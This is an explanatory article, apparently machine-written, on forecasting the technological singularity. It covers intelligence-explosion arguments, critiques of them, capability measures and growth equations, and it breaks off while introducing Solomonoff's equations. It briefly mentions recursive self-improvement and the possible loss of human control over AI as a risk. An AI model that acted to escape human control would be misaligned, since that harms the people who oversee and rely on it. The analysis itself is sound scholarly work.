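# Forecasting the technological singularity and modelling the growth of intelligence

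## What is being forecast when people forecast a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period of technological change so fast or so deep that human affairs as we know them do not continue. In the usual account, artificial intelligence (AI) matches and then exceeds human ability, AI systems help to build their own successors, and the people who began the process can no longer keep up with it. In other accounts, people and machines go through the transition together. Some leave out intelligence and cover only technology and economic growth.

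Forecasters have put dates on the singularity since the 1960s, but the dates are hard to compare because the word refers to several different events. For example, predicting when a machine will first be cleverer than any person does not establish when economic growth will break from its trend.

### Where the idea came from

This use of the word "singularity" goes back to one sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at x = 0. Ulam gave no date or mechanism, did not mention thinking machines, and did not make clear which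 of the two men chose the word.

The mechanism came from the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute that this is certain, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought human survival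 depended on building it early, and he declined to guess what principles its successors would work on.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. In a 2001 interview reproduced in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he remembered first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole because nobody could see into it. His *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) sets out the case at length. It argues that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us, and could create yet more intelligent minds in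 less time. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge distinguished this from what von Neumann seemed to have in mind, which was ordinary progress going very fast. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

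Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, returned the emphasis to the pace of change. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and so deep in its effects that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expects a long exponential trend in information technology to bring it about before the middle of this century. He predicts that people will merge with their machines, whereas Good expected people to be left behind. Kurzweil also states that growth rates will "still be finite" and will look vertical only to people who have not enhanced themselves.

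### Three schools and nine definitions

By 2007, these lines of thought had become mixed together in popular discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of the *accelerating change* school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, is that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive. Vinge's *event horizon* school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, from inside which no signal escapes, and uses the term for a supposed limit beyond which people cannot foresee events. Its core claim is that minds better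 than ours will make the future different in kind, and its strong claim is that nobody can predict what such minds will do without being as clever as they are. The core claim of the *intelligence explosion* school of Good and Yudkowsky is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence rises rapidly until it meets physical limits.

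Yudkowsky points out that the three core claims support one another but the three strong claims mostly conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. The event horizon school must object that the forecaster is trying to outguess a superior mind. The intelligence explosion school must object that the old trend will be far too slow once machines do the research. So a forecaster who takes a date from the accelerating change school and a picture of what follows from another school needs to say where the smooth curve stops applying.

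Three schools turn out to be a simplification. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings from the literature:

| Meaning | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
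| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable from present knowledge |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, for instance artificial minds succeeding humanity |
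| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in a finite time |

Some of these nine meanings can happen together and others exclude each other. Even Vinge's 1993 essay mixes several of them. Under the inflexion-point meaning, the singularity is the moment when acceleration ends, so a forecaster who uses it expects slower progress afterwards, while a follower of Kurzweil expects faster progress. Yudkowsky complains that this definition comes with no argument for why the moment would matter. Sandberg finds that few if any writers think infinite progress is plausible. The word "singularity" does suggest it, however, and he notes that this has led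 people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

The singularities on this list can also differ in scope and timescale. A singularity may be local, when one system or a small group pulls ahead, or global, when the whole economy speeds up. It may unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history.

### People and machines as one system

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The second and third routes combine people and machines, and he called this Intelligence Amplification, in contrast to AI. For example, he wanted chess tournaments open to teams of a person and a program, decision software in which the user guides the program as much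 as the program informs the user, and office networks that make a group more capable than its members.

He thought this was the easier route because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. That is an argument from plausibility, and he called its biological precedents conjectural. He also guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. Nobody had tested this, but it raises a difficulty for any forecast because the score would measure the person and the workstation together.

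*Hybrid intelligence* here means people and machines that reason or do research together, treated as one system. Much current AI research fits this description. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Alan Chan and colleagues, September 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. People were more closely involved in the rest. A forecaster who watches only for a machine that surpasses people on its own could therefore miss a speed-up that people and machines had already produced together.

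### The vocabulary of the loop

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs become its later inputs. For example, better chips run better design software, which helps engineers to make better chips. Most technologies have loops of this kind, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, so a forecast of a singularity has to rest on the strength of a loop rather than its existence. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops in AI development, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, or helps to produce more chips.

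Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every period, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. Kurzweil illustrates it with lily pads that double every few days. The owner of a lake sees that they cover less than one per cent of it and goes on holiday. Seven doublings multiply the lily pads by 128, and they cover the lake by the time he returns. The change looks sudden, although the percentage rate stayed the same. When the percentage rate keeps rising without limit, the growth is *super-exponential*.

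Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, means that AI systems help make more capable AI systems, with or without people in the loop. Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term and report definitions loose enough to cover almost any technology in history, as well as one that requires full automation. The broad sense allows two views of how researchers use AI tools today. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see this use as the early stage of Good's loop, while others compare it to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

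*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* contrasts soft and hard takeoffs, then turns to how long the transition will last. Takeoff speed is a separate matter from recursive self-improvement, because AI could improve itself recursively but slowly.

### Three claims of rising strength

Most forecasts can be sorted by how much they claim about the shape of growth. The weakest claim is that AI progress will become much faster than it is today. A stronger claim is *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which the growth rate keeps rising even though people, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. The strongest is *singular growth*, in which growth reaches infinity at a finite date if its equation holds throughout.

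Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles every twelve months, so that ten doublings take ten years. If AI tools then cut the doubling time to one month and it stays there, ten doublings take ten months. Progress is twelve times faster, but growth after the initial jump is still exponential, so only the weakest claim is true in this case.

Suppose instead that staff and chips stay fixed and successive doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months. Growth now accelerates by itself, and ten doublings take about 35 months. But the running total, 12 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), has no upper bound, so the curve stays finite at every date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on), the times add up to exactly 24 months. By then the equation has passed through infinitely many doublings, and it gives no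 value for month 25.

The worlds are ranked by the shape of their growth, which is a poor guide to how dramatic the change is. By month ten, the world with one-month doublings has multiplied its efficiency about a thousandfold, while neither accelerating world has completed its first doubling. Even a self-sustaining acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the strength of the loops can change as AI improves, so growth may accelerate for a while and then stall at some bottleneck.

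The phrase "intelligence explosion" is now used for claims at opposite ends of this scale. Chan and colleagues at GovAI use it to mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less. They reason that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, because only thousands of people work on frontier AI research and many copies of an AI system can run at once. Cunningham and colleagues, in a paper published the same month, reserve the phrase for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. In the one-month world above, the first group would report an intelligence explosion and the second would deny one, even if they agreed on every measurement. Forethought's definition is closer to GovAI's and requires only that the loop make AI progress very fast. All three describe a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI, but they differ on how sharp it must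 be.

### Four questions a forecast can answer

A forecast of whether a singularity will happen needs a probability and a definition, and ideally a sign that would count against it. Vinge named one such sign, a levelling off of hardware performance beginning in the early 2000s. He expected this if machine intelligence proved impossible or much harder than he thought, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further gains. He returned to the possibility that there will be no singularity in a 2007 talk, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

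A forecast of when the singularity will happen has to specify which event is being dated. Vinge's window was for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, while Kurzweil's mid-century date is for growth so steep that it looks vertical. These events could happen decades apart, so both forecasts could be right, or only one of them could be.

Some forecasts estimate how long AI would take to advance from some starting level to a far higher one, assuming it reaches the starting level. Good's original argument contains no rate, so it is compatible with an explosion that lasts a week or a century. The estimate also depends on what the forecaster measures, since AI software may improve quickly while factories and hospitals change at their old pace.

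*What follows.* GovAI expects a possible flood of scientific breakthroughs, along with risks that include AI-enabled pandemics and the loss of human control over AI. Vinge considered outcomes from human extinction to a golden age in which people become their own successors. The strong claim of the event horizon school is that all such forecasts are worthless. Someone who accepts that claim can still answer the other three questions, because they concern the approach to superhuman intelligence and its speed, and don't require guessing what such an intelligence would choose to do.

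## Checking whether intelligence must compound, and on what scale

I. J. Good argued in a single sentence that a machine better than people at designing machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) broke that argument into a chain of premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Most objections target the assumption that cleverer machines are proportionately better at designing clever machines. That assumption compares amounts of intelligence, so it has no definite meaning without a scale for measuring them.

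### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers defines AI as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
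3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers argues that AI should arrive within centuries and that each later step should follow within decades. He qualifies these claims with "absent defeaters" throughout, because a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine could keep intelligent systems from using their abilities.

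Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. First, the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so his argument does not depend on whether the machine would be conscious.

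The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

The amplification premise contains Good's loop. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator, so it can design a system more intelligent than any its creator could have designed. That system can do the same, and enough repetitions lead to AI++. The loop relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the argument's most crucial assumption.

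Suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence and each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last. Then 49 generations are enough, since 1.1 to the power of 49 is about 107. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. In both cases every machine builds a better machine, as Good said it would, but only the first leads to superintelligence.

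Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is brief. He compares Alan Turing, a pioneer of computing, with an average person, and suggests that Turing's fairly small advantage in design ability was enough to produce a computer rather than "nothing of importance". He accepts that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he thinks a choice by people or machines not to build the next system is more likely to prevent one.

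### Where the objections fall

The two main critics do not dispute the equivalence premise. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the AI researcher Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth.

Thorstad objects that greater intelligence may not bring greater design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Walsh distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving one's own learning. People find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better learners. He also pointed out that deep learning, the method behind speech recognition and most later AI, had not improved itself.

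Chalmers can reply with his alternative argument, which drops the word "intelligence". It needs an ability that grows in proportion to the power to create systems with more of it, and he suggests programming. It also needs a link between that ability and one that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If programming ability compounds and the link holds, scientific reasoning will rise too. This argument is about design ability from the start, although someone still has to show that design ability compounds. More recent evidence also weakens Walsh's factual point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) cites AI systems that found better training algorithms and a faster way to multiply matrices, and that wrote code for new AI systems.

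Walsh also doubts that people could soon improve a learning algorithm that had reached human level. But he attributes deep learning's progress largely to bigger data sets and networks. This supports the extension premise, which requires only that people can improve the method, by whatever means.

Thorstad also objects that the single case of Turing cannot support a claim about many rounds of self-improvement, especially since it comes from a time when easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers can narrow his claim, because proportionality has to hold only until superintelligence arrives and only for one type of system, but in the example above that still means 49 generations. Thorstad is right that the Turing comparison cannot support a claim about so many generations, so the support has to come from measurements of AI research.

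Thorstad argues that research has diminishing returns, and compares it to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. The number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves rather than from who works on them. Walsh adds that if each improvement is half the size of the one before, a system can improve forever without more than doubling its intelligence.

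Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided that the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of AI efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes three times as much work, the next two take 18 and 27 months. Which case applies to AI is an empirical question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of its simulations.

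If nine-tenths of a process can be made instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad uses this arithmetic to argue that a single bottleneck is enough to hold back an intelligence explosion. However, the limit rises if the bottleneck shrinks, reaching a hundredfold speed-up when it makes up one hundredth of the process. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every research task, but runaway growth is still possible if the share left to people shrinks fast enough and AI efficiency rises fast enough.

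*Limits.* Thorstad notes that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Walsh suggests that intelligence itself may have limits, just as human groups seem to have a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships. Nobody has good evidence on where a limit to intelligence would lie. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound. Walsh agrees that there is no reason to put the limit near human intelligence, but sees no more reason to put it far above.

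Walsh adds that computers cannot solve some problems at all, and that the difficulty of others grows too fast for even exponential gains in performance to keep up. This limits what a superintelligence could do, but people cannot solve those problems either. A machine could fail at all of them and still be far better than people at design.

Walsh argues that faster chips alone will not produce superintelligence, just as a dog that thought faster still would not play chess. Chalmers's argument allows for this because he treats speed and intelligence as separate. He uses speed mainly to explain why the later steps would come quickly.

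Walsh also sees no reason why human-level intelligence should be a tipping point. Chalmers can agree, since the loop could in principle start with a less intelligent system that can improve itself. But Chalmers does need evidence that people can build a system capable of continuing the loop, and Walsh is right that assuming they can would assume the conclusion.

Thorstad argues that sustained accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. That is fair, but Chalmers's conclusion does not require the percentage growth rate to rise. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in twenty years. Thorstad gives this doubling rate as an example of growth that may be too slow for an intelligence explosion, but it is fast enough to fit Chalmers's time frame of decades.

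The case for compounding intelligence therefore depends mostly on the proportionality thesis, but rejecting the thesis does not rule out very rapid change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even without recursive self-improvement.

### Ranking machines and giving them numbers

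Another of Thorstad's objections depends on the choice of scale. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows so much more slowly than computing power, an explosion would need an implausible amount of it.

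The chess results are in Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. A lead of *d* points corresponds to odds of 10 to the power *d*/400, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one. Ord explains that an Elo rating is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, defined so that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths.

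Suppose a chess program gains 400 points every ten years and plays an opponent whose rating stays at 2000. Leaving draws aside, the same progress looks like this:

| Measure | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 2000 | 2400 | 2800 | 3200 |
| Odds of beating the opponent | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Share of games won | 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

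The rating grows linearly, the odds of winning grow exponentially, and the share of games won levels off. Thorstad's evidence from chess and Go therefore does not establish whether ability grew slowly or quickly, because the game results do not show which of these measures is the right one for intelligence.

All three rows rank the program's successive versions in the same order. A ranking shows only which system is better, but forecasting growth also requires knowing how much better. A balance can show how much heavier one object is than another, because two one-kilogram bags balance one two-kilogram bag. Intelligence has no agreed equivalent. Tadepalli, for example, considers it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one outstanding researcher.

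Ord separates two difficulties in measuring intelligence. People disagree about what intelligence is, and some define it as the ability to learn new skills efficiently rather than as the skills themselves. Even if everyone agreed on a definition and ranked every AI system by it, they would still have to decide what number to give each system.

This matters for Chalmers because whether a gain is "proportionate" depends on the numbers used to measure intelligence. Suppose people score 100 on some scale and machines rise to 10,000 in steps of 10%. On a second scale, the base-10 logarithm of the first, people score 2 and the same final machines score 4. The machines are a hundred times as intelligent as people on the first scale and twice as intelligent on the second. On the second scale, each generation's gain also shrinks from about 2% to about 1%, instead of staying at 10%.

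Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore accepts only scales that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to mean what it seems to mean. Walsh observes that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, then assumes that some reasonable scale exists. Replacing intelligence with programming ability does not remove the dependence on scale, because the formal version of Chalmers's argument still compares ratios.

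Another option is to avoid assigning intelligence a level. Tadepalli writes that the level of AI technology "has no natural units", so he estimates ratios between rates of improvement, in which the choice of unit cancels out. These ratios are enough for his question of whether a loop sustains itself, but they do not measure how intelligent the resulting systems would be.

### What a logarithm cannot remove

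Some claims about growth do not depend on whether a forecaster takes logarithms. Ord's August 2026 paper shows that taking a logarithm can remove super-exponential growth but not singular growth.

If a quantity A grows exponentially, so that dA/dt = kA, its natural logarithm B obeys dB/dt = k and rises in a straight line. The two accelerating worlds from the previous section show what happens when growth is faster than exponential. In both, the efficiency of AI software keeps doubling. If efficiency starts at 1, its base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings so far.

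In one of those worlds, the nth doubling takes 12/n months, so efficiency grows super-exponentially. The number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of efficiency relative to its starting level, reaches 10 after about 35 months, 20 after 43 and 40 after 51. It doubles about every eight months, so it grows only roughly exponentially.

In the other world, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the number of doublings, like efficiency, passes every finite value before month 24. Taking the logarithm again would not remove the singularity or change its date, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

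Ord calls two measures "similar" if unlimited growth in either one implies unlimited growth in the other. If one reaches infinity by a certain date, so does the other. Two forecasters who use similar measures can disagree about whether progress is exponential simply because one of them took logarithms, but their choice of measure cannot explain a disagreement about whether progress is singular.

### Infinity on one scale and 100% on another

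Some measures are not similar in Ord's sense. His example is reliability, which engineers can express as a success rate or as the average time between failures. If we count tasks instead of time, a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks fails on average once in 10. At 99% it fails once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. The number of tasks per failure is 1 divided by the failure rate, so it has no upper limit, while the success rate can never pass 100%.

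Suppose a system fails on 10% of tasks today and engineers cut this rate by two percentage points a year. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 12.5, then to about 17, 25 and 50, and becomes infinite in the fifth year, when the failure rate reaches zero. A forecaster who plotted tasks per failure would see a curve heading for a singularity on a definite date, even though the success rate rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

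Ord borrows a distinction from physics. A *coordinate singularity* comes from how people measure something and disappears when they measure it differently. Longitude has one at the North Pole, where all the meridians meet and no single value applies, although the surface there is ordinary. An *essential singularity* remains under any choice of coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained singularities at the event horizon and at the centre. The one at the centre is essential, but physicists took decades to establish that the one at the horizon was a coordinate singularity.

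The infinity in the reliability example is a coordinate singularity. It means that the system has stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, which would be useful but would not necessarily transform human affairs. Forecasters who predict infinite growth therefore also need to ask what an infinite value of their measure would mean in practice.

That check also applies to measures that sound more general, such as effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current AI systems good at every intellectual task. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can verify. Performance might level off in fields where programs can't verify answers, so effective compute could in theory grow without limit while a system stayed below human level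 at some kinds of work.

### The METR time horizon and the Epoch index

Forecasters now often use two general measures of AI capability. One is the time horizon, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software and research tasks, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The system's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

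Suppose a system's odds of success halve whenever the task becomes twice as long, and it has even odds on four-hour tasks. It then succeeds on about 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is four hours, but its 80% time horizon is only one hour. These hours are how long the task takes a person, and the AI system may finish much sooner.

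Thorstad asked critics of his chess evidence to name a measure of performance that rises exponentially, and to explain why gains on it should bring proportionate gains in the ability to design AI. Tadepalli's report that the time horizon of leading systems has doubled every four to seven months addresses the first request, but the time horizon alone cannot settle the second. Tadepalli has to add assumptions about how common long research tasks are to estimate how quickly AI is becoming able to take them over.

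A system could have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely intelligent. Ord compares the measure to the average time between failures. If a system had even a small fixed risk of failing in each hour of work, its chance of success would fall below half on a long enough task. On his reading, an infinite horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on tasks of this kind, of any length. The system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing power. The current tasks extend only to about 16 hours of human work, and METR warns against using them to estimate longer horizons.

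The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions or tasks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early systems score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Epoch's statistical model gives each AI system a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply results improve as capability rises. The model fits all these values jointly to the known results. Because some systems have been tested on both easier and harder benchmarks, the index can place all the benchmarks on one scale and compare systems that were never tested on the same one.

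In this model, the expected result on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))), where C is the system's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s its slope. The odds of success therefore multiply by a fixed factor whenever capability rises by a fixed number of points. If ten points triple the odds on some benchmark, a system at 50% moves to 75%, then 90%, then about 96%. Like an Elo rating, the index is logarithmic, and its zero point and unit are set by convention, so a system that scores 150 can't be called 50% more capable than one that scores 100.

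When the index rises steadily, the score grows linearly in points and the odds of success grow exponentially. If the number of points gained per year increases, progress has sped up as measured by the index, which is useful evidence for the weakest of the three claims in the previous section. It does not establish that intelligence is growing super-exponentially, because that depends on the scale. Under the formula, only an infinite capability score would give an expected result of exactly 100%. Perfect results on every benchmark in the index, if systems could reach them, would therefore produce another coordinate singularity, and Epoch would need harder tests to learn anything more.

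Both measures record what AI systems achieve but don't identify the cause. A rise could come from more chips, more human researchers, or AI systems that improve their successors, and only the last is the loop in Chalmers's argument. Both also normally score AI systems working without human help, so they can miss a speed-up that comes from hybrid intelligence.

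## Choosing a growth equation and testing whether it runs to infinity

Once a forecaster has chosen a measure of AI capability, the next choice is an equation for how it grows. Many models of an intelligence explosion start from

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the measure, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and k is a constant. The power p, called the *growth exponent*, describes how strongly past progress speeds up further progress. Ord and others write it as r. When A doubles, the rate of increase stays the same at p = 0, doubles at p = 1 and quadruples at p = 2. In models of research, p depends on how much extra researchers help and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

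### Three values of the growth exponent

Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating gives the solution for every p except 1:

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt

where A₀ is the value of A at the start. At p = 1 the solution is the ordinary exponential, A = A₀e^(kt).

When p is between 0 and 1, A grows as a power of time: as the square at p = 1/2, for example, and roughly as the fifth power at p = 0.8. It never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When p is above 1, the term (1 − p)kt is negative, so the right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at a definite date. The left-hand side can only be zero if A is infinite. A therefore reaches infinity at

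t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

If A starts at 1 and k = 0.7 a year, A initially grows at a rate of 70% a year whatever the exponent.

| Years elapsed | A at p = 0.8 | A at p = 1 | A at p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 16 | 61 |
| 6 | 21 | 67 | 9,537 |
| 7 | 30 | 134 | 312,500,000 |
| 7.14 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The first doubling takes about a year in all three cases. At p = 0.8, each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. At p = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and at p = 1.2, each takes 13% less time than the one before. Because the doubling times at p = 1.2 shrink by a fixed percentage, they add up to a finite total, 7.14 years.

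A small error in p can therefore change the forecast from "never" to a specific date. After one year the three curves are within about 10% of one another, a gap that measurement error could easily hide, yet one of them reaches infinity only about six years later. A forecaster who estimates p at 1.0, give or take 0.1, cannot say whether A will reach infinity in 14 years or never.

As p falls towards 1, the date moves gradually from "soon" towards "never". In this example, halving the distance between p and 1 doubles the wait. Growth reaches infinity after 7 years at p = 1.2, after 14 at p = 1.1, after 29 at p = 1.05 and after 143 at p = 1.01. An exponent barely above 1 gives a date so distant that something else would almost certainly change first.

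### A test that works for any equation

AI capability, A, may not grow at a rate proportional to a power of A. A more general equation is dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that gives the rate of increase at each level of capability.

The time a traveller needs for a short stretch of road is its length divided by the traveller's speed. In the same way, the time A needs to rise by a small amount dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives

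t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, the growth is singular and t* is its date; otherwise, A stays finite at every date. The test also requires f to be positive at every level above A₀, because A can't grow past a level where f is zero.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) calls this total the Osgood integral and combines it with a standard comparison rule. A system reaches infinity if it always grows at least as fast as an equation with a finite integral, and does not if it never grows faster than an equation with an infinite one. A forecaster can therefore use upper and lower bounds on f without knowing its exact form.

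Growth can be super-exponential without passing this test. The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation

dA/dt = A(1 + log A)

in which log is the natural logarithm and the extra 1 keeps growth from stalling at A = 1, where log A is zero. The percentage growth rate is 1 + log A, which rises without limit as A does. But the time needed to reach a given A is log(1 + log A), which also has no upper limit, so infinity never arrives. Starting from A = 1, the solution is A = e^(e^t − 1), a double exponential in which the number of doublings itself grows roughly exponentially. An example given earlier, in which the nth doubling takes 12/n months, is a stepwise version of the same growth.

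Growth that never reaches infinity can still be far faster than growth that does. If Moravec's equation also starts with growth of 70% a year, A is about 5 million after four years, compared with 61 for the p = 1.2 curve. At 7.14 years, when the p = 1.2 curve reaches infinity, Moravec's equation gives about 10^64. The p = 1.2 curve overtakes it only in the last ten-thousandth of a second before that point.

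A small change to the equation can determine whether growth runs to infinity. If Moravec squares the factor 1 + log A, growth again reaches infinity at a finite date. Multiplying the equation by 1 + log(1 + log A) instead gives a triple exponential, which is still finite at every date. He could keep adding nested logarithms in this way, getting faster growth each time without an infinity.

In an example from Ord, some measure of intelligence grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is finite at every date, even though the curve looks like it is heading for infinity. Rising growth rates are evidence of super-exponential growth, but they are not enough to show that it reaches infinity in finite time.

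### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

Using these equations requires a reason why capability should speed up its own growth. The computer scientist Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, based one on the falling cost of computing. Ord retells the idea as a simple series. Suppose human researchers have kept computing speeds doubling at regular intervals, and AI researchers then take over that work, running on the computers they improve. Each doubling makes them think twice as fast, which halves the time until the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, when computing speed in the model becomes infinite. The equivalent smooth equation has p = 2.

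Solomonoff's own version includes people and money. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI systems of equal ability, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI, and R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research ability as the whole human community has. His two equations are

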